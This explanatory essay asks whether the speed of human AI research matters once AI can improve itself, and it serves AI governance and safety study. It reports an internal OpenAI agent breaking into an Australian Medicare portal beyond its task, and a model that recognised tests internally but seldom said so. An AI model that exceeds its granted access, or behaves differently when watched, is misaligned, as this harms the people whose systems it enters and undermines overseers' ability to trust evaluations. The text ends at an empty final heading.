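# Whether the speed of human AI research matters once AI can improve itself

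## The question and the terms it depends on

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which are in turn better at developing AI. Computer scientists have discussed it since the 1950s, and the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research and development, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Nobody knows whether the process will keep accelerating, stall or settle somewhere in between. A narrower dispute is whether it matters how fast people work before the process gets going, while they still do, or at least direct, most of the research.

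Some think the speed of human AI research hardly matters once AI can improve itself, because such a system would take over the research and set its own pace. Others think it matters a great deal, because slower human research gives society more time to prepare. Still others doubt that research will ever pass cleanly from humans to machines, in which case the human pace would continue to matter to some extent.

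Suppose two worlds start from the same point and eventually build equally capable AI systems that can take over AI research. People need 5 years to build the system in one world and 30 in the other, perhaps because the slower world has fewer researchers, less money, or laws that slow them down. What differs between the two worlds once each has its system?

### Three things the human pace might change

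The speed of human research may affect only the date at which AI far surpasses human ability. Suppose human research is fast in one world and slow in another, but in both the AI system needs two years to improve itself to that level. The fast world gets there in year 7 and the slow world in year 32, and their histories look alike apart from the 25-year gap. Few people dispute that slower research delays the handover to self-improving AI, although AI help along the way can shorten the delay. They disagree about whether slower research changes anything besides the date.

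Progress after the handover might also be faster or slower in the slow world. That world has had 25 more years to build chips and gather data. If the new system can use all of that at once, the two years might shrink to six months, and the slow world would arrive halfway through year 31. But if whatever slowed research before the handover still slows it afterwards, because the same few people decide which experiments to run, the two years might stretch to ten, and the slow world would arrive in year 40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that slow progress before the handover does not by itself determine whether progress afterwards will be slow or fast.

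Another question is how well things go, meaning whether people keep control of the systems and whether any one company or state ends up with power that nobody can check. This could differ between the two worlds even if the two years after the handover were identical to the day. Twenty-five years is long enough to write laws, train inspectors and learn how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. It is also long enough for a major war, or for a great many people to die of diseases that better AI might have helped cure, so delay is not automatically good.

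A fair amount of the disagreement seems to come from people answering different questions. Those who say the human pace hardly matters are usually thinking of how fast progress will be after the handover, while those who say it matters enormously are usually thinking of the outcome. Both could be right. If anything, someone who expects very fast progress after the handover, regardless of the pace before it, has more reason to care about the years leading up to it, since they may be nearly all the time society gets. Chan and colleagues reason similarly, arguing that progress during such a period would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare beforehand.

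The field uses separate terms for the date and the speed. A *timeline* is how long it takes, counted from now, to reach a stated level of AI capability. A *takeoff* is the period from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. In the first version of the example, the timelines are 5 and 30 years, and the takeoff is two years in both worlds. The length of one does not determine the length of the other. A 30-year timeline could end in a takeoff of a few weeks, so a phrase like "slow AI progress" is of little use until the speaker says which is meant.

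Usage varies, though. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra uses "takeoff speeds" for how quickly and suddenly the world moves from its present state to one in which AI has made people obsolete. Takeoff in this sense begins earlier and includes the years in which AI merely assists researchers, so the same history looks more gradual.

### What AI would be taking over

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. AI systems can take on some of these jobs well before others, so writers differ over when self-improvement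 begins.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. Ord also includes cases where self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or where the gains quickly peter out. The broad use is more helpful here because it doesn't build a dramatic result into the definition. The dramatic result has its own term, *intelligence explosion*, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Self-improvement in Ord's sense is already happening, but it might never lead to an intelligence explosion.

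The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *crossover* for the point after which AI itself does most of the work of improving AI. *Full automation* of AI research means that AI systems can do every task in AI research and development without human researchers. The difference matters for the dispute because people can still hold up progress after the crossover, but not under full automation. For example, if AI does 60% of the work, the crossover has passed, but the people who do the other 40% can still delay everything.

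Full automation would also change the size of the workforce, and Chan and colleagues roughly calculate by how much. They estimate that the computing power OpenAI has for running its models could produce about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which these models generate text). In one set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the calculation treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with a margin of about ten times in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as present ones do. It also leaves open whether millions of researchers could all do useful work,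 since many would duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

### A fast loop and a slow one

AI can improve AI through software or through hardware, and the two routes run at very different speeds.

Software here means the algorithms, data, code and working methods that go into building a model. An AI system might find a way to train models with less computation, or produce better practice problems for them to learn from. Its developer uses the discovery to build or upgrade a model, and the improved model then works on the next discovery. Chan and colleagues say that this redeployment can happen almost immediately. Hardware means compute, which covers the chips that companies use to develop and run AI and the calculations done on them. AI already helps to design chips, but somebody then has to manufacture them, put up a building and connect it to a power supply,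 and this cycle typically takes years.

"Almost immediately" needs some qualification, because training a leading model can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model without starting again. Ord calls the time needed to complete one round of the loop the *generation time*. To see why it matters, suppose a software round takes three months, a hardware round takes three years, and each software round makes the system 20% better. Twelve software rounds fit into one hardware round, making the system almost nine times better before the first new chip arrives. Real gains may be much less regular, and they may well shrink as the easy discoveries run out.

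In both worlds of the example, a takeoff lasting only months would therefore have to come mainly from software running on the chips that existed at the start. The stock of chips is one of the few ways the preceding decades could affect a very fast takeoff. A takeoff that had to wait for new hardware would still depend on factories, construction sites and the people who work in them.

### The two-phase picture

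The claim that the human pace affects only the date assumes that AI takes over AI research in two phases. Cotra describes this picture but objects that it is "too all-or-nothing". In the first phase, people do all the AI research, and progress is fairly steady, so it can be forecast roughly by extending the past trend. Eventually people build an artificial superintelligence, a system better than any human at every task. In the second phase, that system does all the research itself. Human speed no longer limits progress, and years of progress might take days or weeks. The picture owes much to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

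If this picture is right, the speed of human research affects only phase one. It determines when AI starts improving itself but has no effect on how fast AI improves after that.

Some mathematical models in this area contain the same assumption. In the model Chan and colleagues use, the rate of software progress depends on the quality of the software and the amount of research labour spent improving it. For the period after full automation, they set the amount of labour proportional to software quality, since better software means more automated researchers, or more capable ones. The equation then no longer includes human researchers. In this model, two worlds with equally good software and equal compute when full automation begins will follow the same curve afterwards, whether they took 5 years or 30 to reach that point.

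That result follows from an assumption that Ord notes is built into models of this type, which is that all labour is AI labour. He notes that one can also model a mixture of human and AI labour in which the AI share grows over time, though this is more complicated. In a mixture, the speed of human work can keep affecting the total for as long as people contribute anything that machines cannot replace. So the dispute depends less on how capable the eventual system is than on whether AI replaces human labour all at once and, if it doesn't, how long the mixed period lasts.

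In Anthropic's account, whether human speed still matters depends on the scenario. In one of its scenarios, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. The slowest remaining steps limit the overall pace, so human speed would still affect progress. In another, AI systems build their own successors, and human speed would no longer matter because the pace depends entirely on compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. In June 2026, Anthropic thought it was probably heading into the first scenario.

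### How far automation had gone by late 2026

AI development in late 2026 fits neither phase. At Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI systems wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues cite both figures, which come from the company's own measurements. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report from September. Progress had still sped up. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating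 AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Whether the company has passed the crossover depends on what one counts. It is well past that point in lines of code, and appears to be past it in hours worked, at least across the company as a whole. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees by 6 to 1. But the company was only about a quarter of the way to full automation when measured by the share of research that AI leads, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over. That work includes choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends, all of which Anthropic still listed in June as things people do better.

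## The case that slow human research only delays the start

The idea that human speed stops mattering once machines take over AI research is much older than these measurements. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" as soon as people had a machine good enough to design a better one, after which they would hand over every problem in science and technology. Later writers added reasons to expect this and some worries about it. None of them wrote mainly about the pace of human research, so the argument below is a reconstruction from what they have in common.

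1. AI research eventually reaches the crossover, however slowly people work towards it.
2. After the crossover, machine labour comes to dwarf human labour, so the speed of human work has little effect on the speed of progress.
3. What happens after the crossover decides whether things go well or badly for people.

If all of this is true, slower human research delays the outcome without changing it. Most of the work behind this argument went into the claim about labour. Much less went into showing that events after the crossover decide the outcome, which is the weakest part of the argument.

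### Whether the crossover would come

Good thought the hardest part of building an intelligent machine might be near the bottom of the intelligence scale. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could then probably match a human baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for slightly more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good thought it possible but unlikely that machine intelligence had a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were superb at retrieving information but uninspired at everything else.

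He guessed the date would be 1978. Three years later he thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, but this hardly counts against the premise, because the premise is only that the crossover comes eventually. The lack of a deadline does make the premise very hard to test.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, mainly because of competition. Each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages, he argued, that a country banning it would let someone else get there first. He said he would be surprised if machines passed human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. Competition is a good reason to doubt that one country or company could stop the process alone.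 The argument is weaker against an agreement among all the leading developers, and it doesn't show that the technology is possible.

Vinge also described a world in which the crossover never comes. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of the early 1990s might have been ten billion times less powerful than a human brain. Engineers would then have failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and progress would have levelled off in the early 2000s. The limits of human research would continue to constrain progress, because machines would never take over the work. This is harder to believe now that AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Chan and colleagues say that even the possibility of full automation within a few years should be taken seriously.

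*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities, is not necessarily a long way off even if it needs a new paradigm. The essay responds to the common objection that AGI must be distant because large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, can never lead to it. It uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which here means that the best guess for the wait until the next breakthrough is the time since the last one. The transformer, the design that made these models possible, was nine years old when the essay appeared, and modern deep learning was sixteen. The rule therefore predicts a comparable breakthrough in about nine or sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance that it takes only three or five. More researchers, and eventually AI researchers, could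 shorten the wait.

This is a rough way to forecast, and the next paradigm might not lead to AGI. But the premise doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Someone who thinks AGI is two paradigms away still accepts the premise, unless they also think people will never find those paradigms.

### Why machine labour would swamp human labour

Good expected an intelligence explosion because machines would become better than people at designing machines, while Vinge expected one because machines would be faster. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. Vinge thought that machines able to run such trials much faster than people would bring an equally radical change, and that each generation might produce the next in less time.

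Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term *seed AI* for a system that could start improving itself with very little intelligence. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a system that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. After many rounds, it might reach or pass the human level. His idea puts the crossover much earlier than Good did, which leaves human researchers with less to do. Companies instead built the systems of 2026 by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, and those systems became useful for AI research only once they were already quite capable.

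Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to judge how fast a self-improving AI would develop from how fast human AI research has gone. He compares AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium at a steady rate. The reaction would die away if each fission set off fewer than one further fission on average, and keep growing if it set off more than one. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach this threshold between the 56th and 57th layers, and it went critical with the 57th in place. The research had taken years, but the speed of the reaction depended on the neutrons rather than on how fast the physicists worked.

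The comparison illustrates the claim well but isn't evidence for it. Fermi could calculate the threshold because he had good measurements. The nearest equivalent for AI, the returns to research effort, is far less certain.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom gave the idea a more general form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, summarises the relevant chapter, which models a system's improvement with this equation:

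rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom expected optimisation power, the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, to rise in two steps. A system near human level would first attract interest and investment, and later the system itself would contribute more and more as it improved. Recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort, would probably stay level or fall, because developers could buy more hardware and a system that could read quickly might learn from much of the internet. It might fall abruptly if researchers were missing only one key insight. He concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades.

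The equation also shows how the speed of human research could stop mattering. Suppose human and machine labour add together, recalcitrance stays constant, and machine labour would double every year if machines worked alone. With *H* human researchers, machine labour then takes log₂[(*H* + *M*₁) / (*H* + *M*₀)] years to grow from *M*₀ to *M*₁. The table uses invented figures to compare a world with 10,000 human researchers to one with 1,000.

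| Growth in machine labour (researcher-equivalents) | Years with 10,000 people | Years with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 3.2 | 3.3 |

With ten times as many people, the first stage goes seven times as fast, but the last stage goes only about 3% faster. The larger workforce saves about three years, nearly all of it before machine labour reaches 100,000. So in this model the speed of human research matters a great deal up to the crossover and for a while afterwards, but hardly at all after that.

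This result holds even if progress is slow. If recalcitrance rises as the system improves, each stage takes longer in both worlds, but the proportional difference between them still shrinks. Someone could therefore expect a takeoff lasting decades and still think that human speed would make little difference to most of it. The result does require that human and machine labour add together. If only people could do some necessary task, their speed might limit progress even with a million machines.

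*Superintelligence 6* also breaks Bostrom's reasoning into ten steps, some of them unstated in the chapter, and finds the case for a fast takeoff unconvincing. The most disputed step is about the period before the crossover, where Bostrom has to assume either that the extra effort at around human level would produce explosive growth on its own or that the crossover is close. In a comment under the guide, one reader also asks why a human-level system would still have the internet left to read, since it would presumably have read most of it while becoming that capable. Language models did develop in roughly that order. These are serious objections to the speed Bostrom expects, but weaker objections to the claim that human labour eventually becomes a small part of the total.

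### How large the machine workforce might be

Bostrom gave no figures for how much labour machines might contribute, but Chan and colleagues' estimate, described earlier, is 20 million researcher-equivalents, or 2 million at the low end. If a leading company had 5,000 human researchers, it would have 4,000 machine researchers for each human on the central estimate and 400 on the lowest.

The estimate relies on today's running costs. If an expert-level system cost a hundred times as much to run, the central figure would fall to 200,000 and the lowest to 20,000, or only four machines per person. The estimate also uses all of OpenAI's computing power for running models, though a company with customers would presumably want most of it for other things. With only a tenth of that power as well, the lowest figure would be 2,000, fewer than the human staff. The machine workforce is therefore small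 only if several pessimistic assumptions are combined.

An automated workforce that starts small might not stay small for long. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of this came from better hardware, but much came from software. They calculate that, at full automation, the current rate of efficiency gains would make the automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. High running costs would therefore extend the period in which human labour matters, perhaps by a year or several years, but would not make it permanent.

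It is much less clear that all this labour would speed up progress in proportion. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which today's AI researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, and they think progress would slow dramatically. That seems right, but losing nine-tenths of a workforce could hurt far more than a tenfold increase would help, because the remaining people would presumably do the most valuable work first. *Superintelligence 6* offers a small piece of evidence from another field. Public funding for renewable energy research in OECD countries rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, yet several measures of technical progress show surprisingly little effect, and some are almost straight lines. This is only one example, and it concerns money rather than the number of researchers, but it is a reason not to assume that 20 million researchers would produce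 thousands of times more progress.

The argument about the human pace only requires machines to do so much of the work that a faster or slower human contribution barely changes the total. They could do that without being thousands of times more productive than people.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any one project could come to supply most of its own improvements. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and the posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked what would convince an investor that an imaginary company called UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. UberTool would develop a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the best versions to itself, and continue until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries.

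Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking and working. His team carried out the proposal, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team understood where computing was going better than almost anyone else, and it used its own tools to make better ones. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools didn't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

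Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as crucial ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. In his view, bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

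If Hanson is right, human speed would still matter long after a leading AI project had automated its staff, because much of what the project needed would come from outside. A simple model in *Superintelligence 6* compares two projects that each start at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world. One supplies all its own inputs and is past the crossover from the beginning. The other gets most of its help from the world and reaches the crossover only when it is as large as the world. So Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree partly about where the crossover lies, and a project could be much further from it than its staff would think.

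Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He used "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its further work or changes how the competitor itself is built. In his view, recursivity helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A better mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't change the programmer's brain. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he added that people can't access their own source code or copy themselves to experiment on the copies. Hanson was unpersuaded in 2008. He wasn't sure what recursivity meant, and he didn't see why AI systems would build on their earlier successes any better than human teams do.

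*Superintelligence 6* illustrates how weak an ordinary feedback loop can be. Suppose Google makes internet searches 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small would take a very long time to matter. The feedback is much stronger when an AI system does a quarter of the research on its successor, and on this point events have favoured Yudkowsky.

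Hanson was right that no small team would develop AI in isolation. The AI of 2026 came from a large industry and from the writing of a large part of humanity. But his objection assumes that a single project cannot also be a large community. A company that could run millions of automated researchers might contain a larger community of tool builders than any today, and it might find the thousands of small insights by itself. This would work best for software, where its systems could both build and use the tools. It would work much less well for insights that come from running a chip factory or treating patients, and there the rest of the economy could still set the pace.

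Yudkowsky himself described the matter as an open problem in his 2013 technical report, where he treats the intelligence explosion as a question about the growth rate of reinvested intelligence.

### Where the outcome is decided

Even if the crossover comes and machine labour then far exceeds human labour, the pace of human research could still matter, because people's earlier decisions might affect the outcome. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that events after the crossover decide the outcome.

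That claim can mean that the most important consequences come after the crossover, which the writers discussed here clearly believed. Good wrote in 1959 that the result could be utopia or human extinction, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Vinge thought that extinction was possible and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. The claim can also mean that the causes of a good or bad outcome come after the crossover, so that nobody working before it can affect them. The argument depends on this second meaning, which the same writers mostly rejected.

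Good said that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His well-known 1965 line about the last invention that people need ever make applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," a condition Vinge quotes. Somebody has to meet that condition before the machine takes over. Vinge compared the situation to an avalanche, which small things can set off. He thought people couldn't prevent it but could choose the initial conditions, even if it was hard to know which ones would help. According to LessWrong's account of seed AI, success also depends on adequate starting conditions. When Hanson treated the danger as one competitor dominating the rest, Yudkowsky answered that a single mind more powerful than all others could be perfectly benevolent, depending on its values. Its builders would have to get those values right in advance.

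A defender of the argument could reply that extra time before the crossover would be wasted. Yudkowsky's comments in 2021 come close to this. He pointed to the Covid pandemic, in which governments let regulators work at their usual pace and didn't rush to build more factories once rich countries had most of their vaccines. He also expected that developers who stopped to fix alarming behaviour in an AI system would fail, and that somebody else would go ahead anyway. If so, a slow world and a fast world might well end up in the same place. But whether this is true depends on institutions and on how hard it is to make AI safe, so even a perfect understanding of how quickly machines can improve themselves wouldn't settle it.

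The argument does refute the popular claim that there is nothing to prepare for because AI research is going slowly. Progress would also look slow and steady shortly before a crossover. Yudkowsky granted to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, that powerful inventions have forerunners, but he noted that the almost-critical nuclear pile existed only an hour before the critical one. A forerunner that arrives so late leaves far too little time to write laws or learn how to control a new kind of machine.

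Slow progress may still be a reason to think that the crossover is far off, and a society with many urgent problems could reasonably pay less attention to a distant crossover. Good and Vinge, who both made the argument, also thought the date mattered. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge, who expected the crossover within decades, admitted that he would sometimes have preferred to be a thousand years away from it.

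## The case that a slower approach gives society time to adapt

Vinge's wish to be a thousand years away from the crossover makes sense only if people could do something useful with the time. Those who favour a slower approach think people could use it to study early AI systems, pass laws and build defences.

### What the years before the crossover can buy

A slower approach gives people more time to learn how AI systems fail, which they see first-hand while they still do much of the research themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of this work, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Good safety research may therefore be easier to do before the crossover than after it.

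A slower approach also gives governments time to learn how to inspect AI companies. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders could easily miss a sharp acceleration. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does and how fast progress is going. They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, and compare this to the work of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both measures would take time, because somebody has to decide what to measure, write the rules and hire people who can tell when a company's figures look wrong.

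Defences against misuse can take longer to develop when they involve physical things, such as medicines against engineered diseases. The public also needs time. People who have used a weak AI system and seen it make things up or flatter them can better judge what a company promises about a strong one.

Chan and colleagues argue for starting early mainly because they think an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. If a government waited for clear signs before drafting a law, developers might replace the systems in question several times before it finished. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

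Society's need for time to adapt is a reason to prepare early, but not necessarily a reason to slow down. A government that had already prepared would gain little from another decade, while people who needed better medicine in the meantime would lose a lot. Extra time helps only if the preparations would otherwise be unfinished. Chan and colleagues think they are unfinished now, and that full automation within a few years is a serious possibility. If both are true, a few more years could help a great deal.

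### Why adaptation doesn't simply speed up with AI

If AI speeds up research in general, it should also speed up the research that protects people. Chan and colleagues accept that this holds in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit it or help the owner fix it, and both jobs are mostly writing code.

Their contrasting example is disease. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Suppose that designing either takes a year, that producing and administering the vaccine takes another year, and that AI then cuts the design work to a week. The attacker's time falls by 98%, from a year to a week, while the defender's falls by only about half, from two years to a year and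 a week.

The order in which AI gains abilities could affect how much time society has to adapt. An AI system that can help design a pathogen might arrive before anyone has good safeguards against misuse. But AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. Chan and colleagues raise both possibilities. They also note that slow experiments and supply chains might keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology very much, which would delay attackers too.

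Preparation time therefore seems most useful where the threat consists mainly of information and the defence needs factories or the cooperation of millions of people. It is less useful in cybersecurity, but probably still helps, because somebody has to notice a warning and install the fix. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this can slow defenders down.

### Whether AI could do the safety research

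Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It needs no factories, but Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation would speed it up much less than research on making AI more capable, because capability research is easier to score.

An automated researcher can try a change, see whether the new model solves more programming problems, and keep the change if it does. SWE-bench Verified is a standard set of such problems. When it came out in 2024, the best models solved roughly 20% of them, and by early 2026 several solved more than 85%. Nobody has a comparable score for a model's honesty or its willingness to accept correction. Some questions about how an AI system should behave are conceptual, such as what it should do when two people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

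Existing tests may mislead, because a model can behave well when it recognises a test. Lermen cites an examination of Anthropic's Mythos model in which the model's internal workings showed signs of recognising a test in 29% of transcripts, but its written output mentioned being tested in only about 1%.

Even if Lermen is right, automation could still produce more alignment research per year than people do now. But less of it might get done before the next, more capable system arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that automation makes capability research twenty times faster and alignment research five times faster. Five years' worth of alignment research would then get done in a year, but each step in capability would come with only a quarter as much of it as under human researchers today.

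However, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working without human help have found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. Researchers could judge which solutions to that problem were better, so it is the kind of problem on which Lermen would expect automation to work. The argument depends heavily on how much of alignment research is like that, which is unclear.

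People would also struggle to check the work. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers could generate about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would get through about 100 million words. Other AI systems could summarise the output, but people would then need to trust those systems, and making AI systems trustworthy is the problem alignment research is supposed to solve.

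### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would have happened if all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived within ten years. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months and ended with an atomic bomb developed in three months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, leaving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

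MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everything would speed up. If everything had sped up equally, including thought and conversation, history would have followed the same course in less time. In their second version, technology advances at its usual rate but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each new development and decide what to do about it.

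They think something like this is likely. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, whereas AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends lasted until it matched the human total. Progress may not grow in proportion to effort, and they expect slower gains in fields that rely on expensive or slow experiments. But the thought experiment doesn't require a tenfold acceleration. Even at three times the usual pace, a parliament with a five-year term would face fifteen years' worth of new technology between elections.

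MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some of these problems to later AI systems, which will be better at solving them. For example, searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster, since the early work helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

Other problems would arrive before AI could help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and nobody could then use a later, wiser system to undo this because the same group would control it. Some preparations also take a long time. Countries can need years to negotiate a treaty. Politicians and company heads usually hold office for years, so those in charge at the start of an intelligence explosion may well still be in charge at the end.

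Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources it brings to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so they might agree in advance to share. Once one country has clearly won, it has no reason to sign. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but something would still have to make the winner keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard.

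They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, because each step might look too modest to cause alarm. Their example is AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. The share of research that AI leads at Anthropic is a different measure, but it is already about a quarter, so there may not be long left to choose a trigger before somebody passes it.

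### Calendar time and time spent with capable systems

A slower approach doesn't necessarily give people more years of living with capable AI. In the earlier example of a 30-year and a 5-year approach, the slow world might spend its first 25 years with very weak AI and then go through the same five years as the fast world. Or it might go through every stage at a sixth of the speed, so that systems used for six months in the fast world are used for three years. People get more experience with the systems just before the crossover only in the second case.

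Calendar time is enough for some preparations. A country can train public servants or build vaccine factories before seeing the AI system that will make them necessary, as long as it has a rough idea of what is coming. Safety research gains less from calendar time alone, because researchers can't study how a system deceives its testers until they have one that can.

Experience also matters because people are bad at predicting what AI will do to society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who in 2021 predicted what AI would be like in 2026. It calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says that his social predictions mostly got the direction of change wrong, which he has conceded. Most observers did not foresee chatbot companions or the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users.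 A society that spent 25 extra years preparing for AI it had never used might well have prepared for the wrong things.

Society seems to learn what to do more from experience with AI than from the passing of time, but it then needs calendar time to do it. Because the experience has to come first, the most useful years for adapting are those spent with fairly capable systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider starting the intelligence explosion sooner to make it last longer, which would give people fewer years beforehand but more time with good AI advice. Whether this would work depends on how much of an overhang builds up while people wait.

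### How long a response took in 2026

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and had been assigned to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out documents the government later tabled in parliament, from which each step can be timed.

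| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |

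The government took nine days to get the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours of that time. But 83 of the 92 days had passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government. The company found the breach only when it went back over billions of agent runs, and it then waited about another month to report it.

The damage was small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), acting prime minister Richard Marles said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He called the delay in reporting "utterly unacceptable". A government task force will consider whether existing laws are adequate. OpenAI apologised and promised its own task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government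 plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

Officials might have moved faster if patients' records had been at stake. Even so, 92 days is a long time in an intelligence explosion. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold pace, about two and a half years' worth of ordinary technological progress would happen in that time. A law requiring companies to search for such incidents promptly and report them within days could have prevented much of the delay, but legislators would have had to pass it before June.

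### Whether people would use the extra time

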